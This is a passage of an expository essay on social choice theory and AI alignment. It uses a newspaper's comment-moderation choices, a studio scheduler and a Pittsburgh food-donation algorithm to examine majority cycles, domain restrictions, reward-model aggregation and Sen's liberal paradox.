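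The simulation shows that the benefit of talking depends on how people respond to disagreement, although it can't establish how newspaper readers behave. A role's purpose has no obvious effect on how people respond to disagreement. If the newspaper's stakeholders arrive determined to defend their first answers, talking might create a cycle that did not exist before.

### Norms that only permit or forbid

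Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all consequences. There is good reason to expect this even without a common scale, because people can support the same norm for different reasons. Ottonelli and Porello point out that different strands of feminist and liberal thought have supported gender quotas based on different ideas of equality. Similarly, readers might all want the moderator to remove people's home addresses, some to protect the victims and others to protect the newspaper from lawsuits.

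A norm of this kind sorts options into permitted and forbidden. If each stakeholder prefers the options they permit to those they forbid, and is indifferent within each group, majority voting cannot cycle, even if stakeholders disagree about which options are permitted.

To prove this, let A(x) be the number of stakeholders who permit option x, and let b be the number who permit both x and y. A stakeholder prefers x to y only if she permits x and forbids y, so

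number who prefer x to y = A(x) − b

number who prefer y to x = A(y) − b

Option x therefore beats y exactly when A(x) is larger than A(y), so the majority relation ranks the options by how many people permit them and cannot cycle. This holds whether the number of stakeholders is even or odd. Majority voting on such verdicts meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

Permitted-or-forbidden verdicts need not be value-restricted. If each of three stakeholders permits a different setting and forbids the other two, every setting is ranked first by one stakeholder and tied for second and third by the others. This violates Sen's condition, but the majority relation is a three-way tie, not a cycle. Such verdicts are therefore a separate way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, and probably the one that best suits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal.

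The escape depends on stakeholders having no preferences beyond their verdicts. Suppose that behind those verdicts the three stakeholders still rank the light, medium and heavy settings LMH, MHL and HLM. The settings tie if everyone permits only their first choice, or if everyone permits their top two. But if only the third stakeholder permits a second choice, light wins with two votes to one each for medium and heavy. Medium wins if only the first stakeholder permits a second choice, and heavy wins if only the second does. The same rankings can therefore make any of the three settings win, depending on how many settings each stakeholder permits.

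This also gives people a reason to report less tolerance than they have. A stakeholder who cares only whether the chosen option is one he permits can't gain by giving a false verdict. But if the third stakeholder prefers heavy and honestly permits both heavy and light, light wins. If he falsely calls light unacceptable, the result is a three-way tie that heavy might win.

Even honest and unanimous verdicts may leave most of the choice open. If all three stakeholders permit all three settings, the newspaper still has to choose one. A chatbot's developers have far more left to decide, because a ban on abusive answers permits countless different answers to any question, and they must train the system to favour some of them. It is reasonable to say that stakeholders who permit an option have no grounds for complaint when they get it, provided the permitted options differ in ways that hardly matter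 to anyone. Where the differences do matter, people can permit one option and still strongly prefer another, and the stakeholders' rankings of the options left to the developers may form a cycle.

### Setting improper rankings aside

When a cycle does arise, the newspaper could refuse to count some of the rankings in it. Dryzek, whom Ottonelli and Porello quote, thought the purpose of deliberation was to remove preferences that people cannot defend in public. A bounded role seems to make such exclusions easier to justify, because its standards indicate what counts as a proper defence. For example, a reader who wants heavy moderation only to silence his opponents has not given a reason for thinking it good moderation.

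However, a bad reason does not make a ranking improper, because someone else may hold the same ranking for a good reason. A rival newspaper might rank the settings HLM in the hope that either extreme will ruin the comment pages. The newspaper running the vote can justifiably discard that ballot, but it will still have the third stakeholder's HLM, and a list that contains HLM, LMH and MHL is unsafe however few people hold HLM. An orderly vote is guaranteed only if it follows from the role's standards that nobody could have a proper reason for the ranking.

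The newspaper would also need to fix its grounds for exclusion before seeing the ballots, because otherwise it could choose between two winners. Suppose that 35 people rank the settings LMH, 33 rank them MHL and 32 rank them HLM, which gives a majority cycle. Medium wins if the newspaper disqualifies the first group, and light wins if it disqualifies either of the others.

A gentler policy is to discard only the improper part of a ranking. The newspaper might accept the third stakeholder's view that heavy is better than light, but ignore his view of medium, because he dislikes it for its unpredictability and predictability is not among the role's standards. If the other two stakeholders rank the settings LMH and MHL, medium wins as the only setting that no other beats, even though the third stakeholder ranked it last.

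The newspaper could prevent a cycle by revising the standards in one of two ways. It could declare that predictability is no part of good moderation, in which case the remaining rankings are single-peaked on the strictness dial, provided no one has another reason to rank medium last. Or it could declare that no unpredictable setting can be good moderation. If everyone agrees that only medium is unpredictable, all the proper rankings then put medium last and the vote is between light and heavy. But the third stakeholder disagrees with the other two about whether predictability counts, so the newspaper has to decide their dispute before it can say whose ranking is improper.

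## Roles judged by two or more standards

The newspaper's stakeholders disagreed about whether predictability is one of the moderator's standards. AI developers often name several standards from the start. Anthropic, for instance, asked people to compare its language models' answers by how helpful, honest and harmless they were. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, trace this practice to 2022 and note that it led to Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the comparisons.

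A role like this lacks the single scale of performance that the argument from a shared purpose required. Two people can accept all three standards, agree on how well each answer meets them, and still rank the answers differently because one worries more about harm. Whether such differences can produce a majority cycle depends mainly on the number of standards and how people trade one off against another.

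### Two standards traded at a constant rate

Suppose the newspaper scores three moderation policies out of 10 for openness (how much legitimate discussion gets through) and protection (how much abuse does not). Everyone accepts the scores and wants more of both. Stakeholders differ only in the weight w that they give to protection:

value = (1 − w) × openness + w × protection

| Policy | Openness | Protection | Value if w = 0.2 | Value if w = 0.55 | Value if w = 0.8 |
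|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.15 | 3.4 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| R | 3 | 8 | 4 | 5.75 | 7 |

The three stakeholders rank the policies PQR, QRP and RQP. Q beats both P and R 2–1, and R beats P 2–1, so the majority ranking is QRP. The stakeholder with the middle weight has the same ranking.

As w rises, the gap between any two policies' values changes at a constant rate, so it can change sign only once. P falls behind Q when w passes 3/7 and behind R when w passes 1/2, and Q falls behind R when w passes 0.6. A profile is single-crossing if the stakeholders can be ordered so that, for each pair of options, preference switches at most once along the order. Ordering the newspaper's stakeholders by their weights satisfies this condition. Single-peakedness instead requires an order of the options.

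This is List's condition for judges, applied to pairs of options. With an odd number of stakeholders, the middle person is on the larger side of every vote, so her ranking is the majority ranking. Elkind and colleagues credit this result to Rothstein. It is stronger than Black's theorem, under which the median stakeholder's favourite wins but the full majority ranking may be one that nobody holds. With an even number, one option beats another exactly when both middle people prefer it, so strict victories still cannot form a cycle.

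A single-crossing profile of m options contains at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different rankings. For eight options the maximum is 29, compared with 128 for a single-peaked profile. But neither condition implies the other. Suppose the newspaper adds a mediocre policy, S, that scores 5 on both standards, and the three stakeholders rank the policies PQSR, QRPS and RQSP. Three different policies come last, so the profile is not single-peaked on any axis. The majority ranking is still the middle stakeholder's, QRPS.

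Policy S also breaks Ottonelli and Porello's requirement that the two values rank the options in exactly opposite orders, because Q is better than S on both. Meeting the requirement would not guarantee single-peakedness. If Q scored only 5 for openness and 4 for protection, the two standards would still rank P, Q and R in opposite orders, but the stakeholders' rankings would be PQR, RPQ and RQP. Each policy again comes last for someone, so the rankings are not single-peaked, but majority voting still works.

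A role with two standards can therefore be safe for majority voting even if it doesn't give people a common axis. In the newspaper example, this requires everyone to accept the same scores, and each person's weighting of the two standards to stay the same whatever the scores are.

### Thresholds and vetoes

People often refuse to trade one standard against another at a constant rate. Suppose the stakeholder with w = 0.8 leaves, and a new one arrives who thinks that any policy scoring below 8 for protection exposes the newspaper to lawsuits. He ranks such policies below any that score 8 or more, and otherwise uses a weight of 0.2. Only R scores 8 or more, so he ranks it first, and his weight puts P above Q, which makes his ranking RPQ. Combined with the two remaining stakeholders' rankings, PQR and QRP, this produces a majority cycle in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P.

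If a person's weight is constant, one number describes that person, which is why the people in the newspaper case could be ordered along a line. Describing the newcomer takes two numbers, a weight and a threshold. His weight alone would place him beside the first stakeholder, but they disagree about R.

If people may trade the two standards off in any way they like, wanting more of both rules out no ranking of these three policies, because none of them is better than another on both standards. Constant weights produce four of the six possible rankings, and thresholds produce the other two, RPQ and PRQ. The newcomer holds RPQ, and someone who demands a 9 for openness and otherwise gives protection a weight of 0.8 holds PRQ.

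Assuming that preferences are convex would also prevent this cycle, and is milder than assuming constant weights. Preferences are convex if a mixture of two options is never worse than both of them. A half-and-half mixture of P and R would score 6 for openness and 5 for protection, which is slightly worse than Q. Anyone with convex preferences who wants more of both standards therefore ranks Q above at least one of P and R. If everyone has such preferences, the profile is single-peaked with Q in the middle. The newcomer's preferences are not convex, because he ranks the mixture below both P and R.

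The same argument applies to longer lists of policies in which each further gain in protection requires giving up more openness than the last. The newspaper could look for this pattern in last year's comments, but it would still have to ask whether anyone has a threshold.

A threshold that the role imposes on everyone works differently because it removes options. If the newspaper required a score of at least 5 for protection, P would drop out and the original three stakeholders would choose Q over R by 2–1. If it required 7, only R would be left. Either threshold avoids the cycle, but its level may also determine which option wins.

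### A third standard

Now suppose that predictability also counts. Three readers each give a weight of 0.8 to a different standard and 0.1 to each of the other two. The last three columns show how each reader values the policies:

| Policy | Openness | Protection | Predictability | Openness reader | Protection reader | Predictability reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 3 | 6 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
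| Q | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| R | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

The three readers' rankings are PQR, QRP and RPQ, so P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by 2–1. None of them has a threshold or disputes a score. The profile is not single-crossing, because each reader is outvoted on a different pair, just as each judge on the newspaper's panel was outvoted on a different question.

The rankings, and so the cycle, would be the same if each reader gave a weight of 0.34 to one standard and 0.33 to each of the others. The policies' values would then differ by only a few hundredths of a point, and the newspaper could pick one at random without doing much harm. But with weights of 0.8, whichever policy it picks gives one reader less than half the value of his favourite. Averaging the readers' weights doesn't settle the choice, because each standard then counts for a third and all three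 policies score 6.

The profile is single-crossing whenever one number is enough to describe how people's weights differ, provided the weights change at constant rates as that number rises. For example, suppose there are three standards, everyone agrees that protection and predictability matter equally, and people differ only over how much openness matters. Those who give openness more than a third of the weight rank the policies PQR, and those who give it less rank them RQP. With two standards, one number is always enough because the weights must add up to 1. With three, agreement on the list of standards leaves two weights open, so the stakeholders would also have to agree on something about the standards' relative importance.

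### Favourite points in a plane

So far everyone has wanted as much as possible of each standard. In the plane of strictness and delay that Le Breton and Weymark's result covers, people instead have a favourite point and prefer policies closer to it. Let strictness and the delay in hours both run from 0 to 6, with one step of strictness counting the same as one hour. A light-touch reader's favourite is (0, 0). A strict reader wants a strong filter and no delay, (6, 0). A patient reader wants a weak filter and a long delay so that an editor can look at the comment, (0, 6). The table gives each reader's distance from three policies:

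| Policy | Light-touch reader | Strict reader | Patient reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| (4, 2) | 4.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| (0, 4) | 4.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 |

Two of the three readers are closer to (4, 2) than to (2, 0), two are closer to (2, 0) than to (0, 4), and two are closer to (0, 4) than to (4, 2). On either dimension alone, all three have single-peaked preferences.

It is rare for some other policy in the plane to beat them all. Charles Plott showed this in a theorem published in 1967, which McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) describe in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*. Plott assumed a finite number of voters with smooth (differentiable) utility functions, at most one of whom has the point in question as a favourite. Then no small change can beat that point if and only if all the other voters can be split into pairs whose members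 want to move in exactly opposite directions.

With three readers, an unbeaten policy therefore requires one reader's favourite to lie exactly on the line between the other two. If the light-touch reader's favourite moved to (3, 3), that policy would beat every other. If it moved to (3.1, 3), every policy would lose to some other.

The restriction to one voter at the point matters, as McKelvey and colleagues emphasise. Suppose two more readers join the original three and both have (2, 2) as their favourite. This point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three favourites, so any move away from it takes the moderator further from at least one of those three readers. That reader and the two newcomers form a majority for (2, 2), even though the original three don't pair off. Readers are unlikely to share a favourite on a continuous scale but quite likely to share one on a dial with a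 few settings.

The difficulty remains even with a very large number of voters. McKelvey and colleagues extended Plott's theorem to continuous distributions of voters and concluded that an unbeaten point would still be rare. When preferences depend on ordinary distance from each voter's favourite, an unbeaten point must be a total median, meaning that every line through it has no more than half the favourites on either side. A perfectly symmetric distribution of favourites has such a point, but there is little reason to expect newspaper readers' favourites to be distributed that way.

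### Why smooth preferences do not help

Plott's theorem is about whether a winner exists. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, asked whether conditions such as value restriction could hold when the options form a region with two or more dimensions. He assumed differentiable, quasi-concave utility functions, which make people's preferences smooth and convex. Even "a very modest degree of heterogeneity of tastes" violates the conditions, and he thought they were probably not much less restrictive than requiring complete unanimity.

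*A Remark on Similarity Conditions* (1975) states Kramer's result more exactly. At any point, each person has a direction in which their utility rises fastest. If there is a point where no two of three people's directions lie on one line and none is a positive combination of the other two, every condition that works by excluding rankings fails in the region around that point.

The three readers' directions point towards their favourites and meet the description at (2, 2) and at every other point inside the triangle. If the newspaper can choose any policy in the plane, any three readers whose favourites do not lie on a line are enough to violate value restriction.

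Kramer's theorem requires that policies can vary in every direction. It therefore does not apply to P, Q and R in the first example, or to any other set of policies along a single curve, which is why convex preferences could prevent a cycle there. A few fixed policies scattered across a plane may also avoid a cycle, depending on where they lie.

### From any policy to almost any other

When every policy loses to some other in a majority vote, the resulting cycles usually spread over the whole policy space. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that a sequence of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other, assuming only that people's utilities are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Someone who controls the sequence of votes can therefore reach nearly any outcome, including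 one that everybody likes less than the starting point.

The three readers can show this in three votes:

| Vote | Light-touch reader | Strict reader | Patient reader | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) against (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 3) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (0, 4) against (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0) against (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

All three readers prefer (3, 3), where they began, to (4, 4), where they ended.

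This shows only what an agenda-setter could do. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that moving votes towards the centre is much easier than moving them away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end in the central area. They measure the limits with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the favourites on either side. A single vote can move the outcome further from the yolk's centre by at most the yolk's diameter. For the three readers this diameter is about 3.5, more than half the length of the dial, so the limit is loose. In a larger group with a smaller yolk, an agenda-setter would need many carefully chosen votes to move the outcome far from the centre, and someone would probably notice.

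The newspaper also controls which policies are available. Because there are only six strictness steps and six delays, some of the paths that McKelvey's theorem describes don't exist. For example, no policy inside the square loses to (6, 6), so no sequence of votes can end at (6, 6) unless it starts there.

### Two axes that exclude nothing

A natural response is to extend single-peakedness to two dimensions. Under the definition that Elkind and colleagues propose, if an option lies between two others on both axes, nobody may rank it below both. This generalises Black's condition so far that every profile with four or fewer options satisfies it.

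Suppose four options, numbered 1 to 4, are ordered 1-2-3-4 on the first axis and 2-4-1-3 on the second. Among options 1, 2 and 3, option 2 is in the middle on the first axis, but option 1 is in the middle on the second. Every other set of three also has a different middle option on each axis. Because no option lies between the same two others on both axes, all 24 rankings of the four options satisfy the definition and may occur together.

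With five options, at least one must lie between two others on both axes. A well-chosen pair of axes excludes only the rankings that put that option below both of the others, which leaves 80 of the 120 possible rankings, compared with 16 for a single axis. With three well-chosen axes, every profile of up to 16 options counts as single-peaked.

Fixing the axes beforehand would make the condition somewhat more demanding, but it would not necessarily prevent a cycle. The readers' axes are strictness and delay, and their preferences cycle over three policies. Among these, (2, 0) has the middle strictness and (4, 2) has the middle delay. We therefore learn very little about whether people's rankings are safe to combine from finding that they think about a role in two dimensions.

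### Deciding one standard at a time

If preferences on each dimension are orderly, the newspaper could hold separate votes on strictness and delay. Gerald Kramer studied this kind of voting in 1972. In 1979, Kenneth Shepsle modelled legislatures in which each committee controls one dimension and amendments must stay within that dimension. He called the stable results structure-induced equilibria because the rules produce a stability that the preferences alone do not.

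The three readers' favourite strictness levels are 0, 6 and 0, and their favourite delays are 0, 0 and 6. Both medians are 0, so the result is (0, 0), the light-touch reader's favourite. No change to strictness alone or delay alone can win a majority. The procedure is easy to explain, and no reader can gain by exaggerating.

The result, (0, 0), still loses to a package, (2, 2), that the procedure does not let anyone propose. The strict and patient readers are each 6 units from (0, 0) but only about 4.5 from (2, 2), so both would vote for the package. They get no moderation because each wants something the other two readers oppose.

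The outcome also depends on how the newspaper divides the decision. It might instead ask how much moderation there should be in total (strictness plus delay), and then how far strictness should exceed delay. The three readers' favourite totals are 0, 6 and 6, with a median of 6. Their favourite differences are 0, 6 and −6, with a median of 0. The result is now (3, 3), a moderately strict filter with a three-hour delay, instead of no moderation, even though the readers' preferences are the same and both ways of dividing the decision are reasonable.

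With three dimensions, the procedure can choose an outcome even though everyone prefers a particular alternative. Suppose the newspaper also decides how severely to punish repeat offenders, again from 0 to 6. Three readers each want a different one of the three measures at full strength and the other two switched off, so their favourites are (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6). The median on each dimension is 0, so the procedure chooses (0, 0, 0), which is 6 units from each favourite. All three readers prefer (2, 2, 2), which is only about 4.9 units away.

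If an odd number of readers judge packages on two dimensions, and their preferences depend on distance from their ideal package, no package can be better for everyone than the package of medians. A better package would have to lie in a direction from the medians that every reader favours. On each dimension, though, a majority wants no movement that way. The two majorities share at least one member, who would oppose the package. This argument does not extend to three dimensions, because three majorities need not have a member in common.

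The textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes the same weakness for yes-or-no features. In "voting by committees", each feature has its own list of coalitions large enough to adopt it. On a suitable domain, committee rules are the only ones that let any combination of features win and never reward a false report, but they generally violate Pareto efficiency. A newspaper that wants honest answers about separate features may therefore have to accept one combination even though everyone prefers another.

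### When one standard depends on another

Voting on one standard at a time makes most sense if preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants on one standard does not depend on what happens on the others. Not all preferences are separable, but the three readers' are. The strict reader, for example, wants a strictness of 6 whatever the delay.

Suppose the newspaper holds separate votes on whether to adopt a strict filter and whether to employ human editors to hear appeals. Doing both would be so expensive that the newspaper would have to charge for access.

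| Reader | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | both | filter only | appeals only | neither |
| Second | filter only | neither | appeals only | both |
| Third | appeals only | neither | filter only | both |

If readers vote on the filter and the appeals separately, each following their favourite combination, both pass 2–1. The newspaper then adopts both and introduces a charge. Two of the three readers consider this the worst outcome, so it loses a majority vote against each of the other three combinations.

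Holding the votes in sequence avoids this result, but the outcome then depends on the order. If the filter comes first and passes, the second and third readers then reject appeals, and the newspaper ends up with only the filter. If appeals come first, it ends up with only appeals. This assumes that readers do not look ahead in the first vote. If they do, the filter wins in either order.

*Aggregation* applies the idea to language models. If raters' preferences were separable across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, developers could aggregate their judgements on each standard independently. According to the chapter, this separability is doubtful because a very helpful answer may necessarily involve some risk of harm.

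That example combines two problems. A rater's preferences may be separable even though the available answers are not. She might want more help at any level of risk and less risk at any level of help, but still face a question about dangerous chemicals that has no answer both detailed and safe. Separate votes on help and risk could then select a combination that no available answer has. Developers would need to vote on answers, or on policies for producing them, and the three-standard cycle could return.

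### Linear preferences over fixed features

Recent theoretical work on reward models assumes something close to constant weights. A language model can represent each answer by a fixed list of numbers, known as an embedding. In the "linear social choice" model that Ge and colleagues introduced in 2024, each voter scores an answer by a weighted sum of those numbers:

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

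Hollender and Kraiczy treat each written principle, such as harmlessness, as a voter. The reward model has the same form and learns its own weights from the voters' comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy motivate the formula with the hypothesis that such models represent some high-level concepts as directions in the embedding.

Linearity does little to prevent cycles. As Hollender and Kraiczy observe, when three answers do not lie on a straight line, a linear score can produce any differences in reward among them. Voters with suitable weights can therefore rank the three in all six possible orders. The two-standard example could not produce a cycle because everyone's weights were also positive. If some people want less of a feature that others want more of, a cycle can arise with only two features.

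Training a reward model can fail even where majority voting works. Ge and colleagues showed that the best-fitting linear reward can score one answer above another that every voter prefers, which violates the Pareto condition. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can also happen with polynomial reward models of any fixed degree, and they find failures for simple neural networks of fixed width. Their polynomial example has two standards and three voters, none of whom gives either standard a negative weight. Two voters care only about the first standard and one cares only about the second, so the majority ranking is the ranking by the first.

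The simplest version of Hollender and Kraiczy's example has four answers. Two are almost identical, but one is slightly better on both standards. The other two are far away, along a line where an answer loses two points on the second standard for each point it gains on the first. The majority prefers answers further along this line, so the fitted reward has to rise in that direction. The negative of the sum of the two standards rises in that direction, because −1 + 2 is positive, and Hollender and Kraiczy position the answers so that this score is almost exactly the best fit. The reward model therefore ranks the distant answers as the majority does, but it gives the slightly better of the two similar answers a lower reward, even though all three voters prefer it.

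The comparisons between distant answers outweigh the one comparison on which everyone agrees. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore suggest changing the data. They prove, under further assumptions, that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences when the compared answers differ by equal amounts and in directions spread evenly through the embedding. Even in this idealised setting, the reward can contradict a transitive majority ranking.

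Here the voters are principles, and a majority of principles is not equivalent to a majority of people. In the three-standard example, openness ranks the policies PQR, protection ranks them QRP, and predictability ranks them RPQ. A single reader who always preferred the policy that was better on more standards would prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, so that reader's preferences would be cyclic even before being combined with anyone else's.

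## Stakeholders with opposed interests in one role

The readers all wanted more openness and more protection, though they weighed the two differently. But many AI systems allocate something people compete for, so one person's gain is another's loss. Stakeholders can then agree on the role's purpose, its standards and all the facts, and still want different settings. Narrowing the role may not help, because the conflict can arise even when a system only divides up a fixed number of hours.

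### Dividing 100 hours

Suppose the newspaper's video studio is available for 100 hours a week, and an AI scheduler divides those hours among the news, sport and culture desks. Each desk has one vote and cares only about its own hours. The scheduler offers three divisions:

| Division | News | Sport | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| y | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| z | 30 | 20 | 50 |

From best to worst, the news desk ranks the three divisions of hours x, z, y, the sport desk ranks them y, x, z, and the culture desk ranks them z, y, x. Sport and culture both get more hours from y than from x, so y beats x by 2–1. News and sport prefer x to z, and news and culture prefer z to y, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This happens even though the desks agree on what the scheduler is for and on how many hours each desk gets under each division.

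Adding more divisions to the list can't produce a lasting winner, because every division loses to some other. If news has any hours, splitting them equally between sport and culture makes both of those desks better off, and they outvote news. Even an equal split therefore loses to one that gives sport and culture 50 hours each. If news has no hours, the same move works against sport or culture. With more than three desks the majority is larger, since one desk loses its hours and all the others gain.

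Some divisions are more exposed than others. Let a, b and c be the fractions of the total that news, sport and culture receive, and picture all the possible divisions as the points of a triangle. The divisions that give sport more than b and culture more than c form a smaller triangle of the same shape, with sides a times as long, so they cover a² of the area. Adding the other two pairs of desks gives

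proportion of all divisions that beat (a, b, c) = a² + b² + c²

Each of x, y and z loses to 38% of all possible divisions. An equal split loses to a third of them, the fewest of any division.

Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, uses dividing a cake as an example. When people want to maximise their own shares and don't care what others get, majority rule "will tend to be thoroughly inconsistent". He contrasts this with an electorate outraged by a famine, which may be nearly unanimous. He adds that the inconsistencies can recede when people form parties, bargain, and bring general attitudes to equity or justice into the decision.

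A concern for equality would not break the cycle over x, y and z, because all three contain the same shares of 50, 30 and 20. It might, however, lead the newspaper to add an equal split to the list. The equal split beats each of the other three by 2–1, even if the desks are entirely selfish, because the two desks that would otherwise get 30 and 20 hours vote for it. But it would lose to a proposal that gave news and sport 45 hours each and culture 10.

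### Comparing what people get

Sen doubts that voting is the right way to settle such questions. A vote shows that culture prefers z to x, but not whether culture needs the hours more than news does. He reports that Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds once a procedure is allowed to compare how well off different people are. Knowing who is worse off is enough, whereas measuring each person's utility numerically does not help without such comparisons.

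Suppose a normal week's programmes require 40 studio hours for news, 20 for sport and 20 for culture. The scheduler can then compare how much of its requirement each desk receives:

| Division | News | Sport | Culture | Worst-served desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 125% | 150% | 100% | 100% |
| y | 50% | 250% | 150% | 50% |
| z | 75% | 100% | 250% | 75% |

Ranking divisions by how well they serve the worst-served desk gives the order xzy. It cannot produce a cycle because it gives each division a single number. The best possible division by this measure is 50 hours for news and 25 for each of the other desks, which gives every desk 125% of its requirement.

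The desks' rankings still form a cycle, so the role has not created a domain restriction. It has added information that the votes left out. A narrow job makes this easier, since comparing people's need for studio time is much easier than comparing how well their lives are going. But each desk now has a reason to overstate its need, and the sport desk, which would do best under y, may object to the measure itself.

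### A food-donation service in Pittsburgh

The same conflict arises in real cases. Boston commissioned software to set school start times that would reduce racial disparities, but the community objected and the city never adopted it. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) write in *WeBuildAI* that the software's designers had overlooked important values and constraints of the people it affected. Lee and colleagues tried to avoid this mistake by letting stakeholders design an allocation algorithm themselves.

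They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes on surplus food. A shop or canteen reports a donation, a staff member chooses an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. Staff often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. An algorithm that minimised driving would suit volunteers, but it would favour recipients in wealthier areas, where many donors are. Sending food where the need was greatest could mean longer drives, which would make it harder for staff to find volunteers.

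Over a year, the researchers recruited three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Fifteen of the 23 completed every individual session. The researchers explained that the people who eat the food took no part because they generally knew nothing about the delivery process and the charity had no contact details for them. The staff of recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

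The researchers chose eight factors for the algorithm to consider, including travel time, poverty rate and the date of the last donation. They drew on *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, an earlier study by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo of what the charity's stakeholders considered fair. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, and a computer fitted a weighted sum of the factors to the answers. Some participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who chose between the two models, ten preferred the fitted one.

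For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the eligible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings. All but one participant thought the groups should have unequal influence. Lee and colleagues averaged their suggestions, which gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each staff member's model therefore counted for about eight times as much as a donor's. A staff member still made the final choice from the top twelve recipients.

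The groups agreed on more than their interests would suggest. All of them ranked distance among the three most important factors, and all favoured poorer areas with less access to fresh food. They disagreed mainly about how to weight the factors. Staff gave much more weight to travel time and the last donation, while the other groups weighted everything except an organisation's size fairly evenly. Participants were divided on whether larger or smaller organisations should have priority. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to the factors she cared about most.

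Some volunteers gave recipients' needs as much weight as short journeys, although the staff had assumed they would put short journeys first. People's rankings therefore can't be inferred from what they stand to gain alone. The method may also have encouraged impartiality, because participants compared descriptions without names or addresses. An organisation could still favour recipients of its own size, and the participants were a small, self-selected group.

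Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. On a scale where 0 means that every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets them all, it scored 42, compared with 68 for the staff's actual decisions. It also sent more food to poorer areas and cut the median journey from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The old allocations could therefore be improved on several measures at once, but this doesn't show that the stakeholders' rankings were free of majority cycles, because the Borda count returns a ranking even when there are cycles.

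The researchers planned to deploy the system next and to involve the clients. They also wanted to study groups with polarised opinions, where they suspected that voting might need to be supported by public discussion. Few later projects seem to have given stakeholders as much control. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviews 80 papers that describe their approach as "participatory AI" and finds that most consult stakeholders about particular settings without letting them make the key design decisions. The next section covers a 2026 analysis that addresses whether people's preferences about allocating food or kidneys cycle in practice.

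### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970, Sen identified a conflict that does not depend on majority voting. Some choices seem to belong to one person. If you want pink walls in your own home, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white. Sen's condition of minimal liberalism requires only that at least two people each be decisive over one such pair of options, meaning that if they prefer one option of the pair, the group may not choose the other.

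Sen proved that no procedure can meet this condition for every profile and also respect unanimous preferences. *Aggregation* presents his example of two people, Prude and Lewd, and a scandalous book. Either Prude reads it (a), Lewd reads it (b) or no one does (c).

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | c, no one reads it | a, Prude reads it | b, Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | a, Prude reads it | b, Lewd reads it | c, no one reads it |

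Either Prude reads the book (a), Lewd reads it (b), or neither does (c). Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. Prude may decide between a and c, which rules out a. Lewd may decide between b and c, which rules out c. Both prefer a to b, which rules out b, so no option remains.

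These rankings are single-peaked on the axis b, a, c because neither person ranks a last. If a third person joins who shares Lewd's ranking, the majority ranking is a-b-c, and the group tells Prude to read the book. The majority ranking is consistent, but it overrides a choice that was supposed to be Prude's own.

The conflict can arise even when the two protected pairs have no option in common. Suppose one person decides between w and x and another decides between y and z. From best to worst, the first ranks the options z, w, x, y and the second ranks them x, y, z, w. The first person's right rules out x, and the second's rules out z. Both people prefer x to y and z to w, which rules out y and w and leaves no option. Yet both rankings are single-peaked on the axis y, x, z, w.

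A different domain restriction, ruling out "nosy" preferences, does help. *Aggregation* calls a preference nosy if it concerns what happens to other people. If Prude cared only about whether Prude reads the book, and Lewd only about whether Lewd does, Prude would rank b and c equally above a, and Lewd would rank b above a and c. Lewd could then read the book without violating either person's right or any unanimous preference. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* describes domain restriction as a standard way out of the paradox, but questions whether it works as easily for Philip Pettit's "republican" account of freedom, which holds that people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them.

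Ruling out nosy preferences is harder to justify for many AI systems than for a book. The examples in *Aggregation* include people who do not want others to get bomb-building instructions or see someone's private data. Newspapers have moderators largely because people have reasonable concerns about what others read.

### Mishra's case for narrow alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to the raters who train language models. One example is a classroom chatbot, where a student may not want to encounter language she considers racist. If this is a private matter on which other users should have no say, Sen's theorem implies that no democratic training procedure can guarantee that every such preference is respected. Mishra concludes that alignment with everyone is impossible and that developers should build separate models, each aligned with a particular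 group or task.

Sen proved only that a procedure must fail for some possible preference profiles, which is weaker than Mishra's claim that any AI system trained by RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". If users' private preferences do not conflict with what everyone wants, a single model may respect them all.

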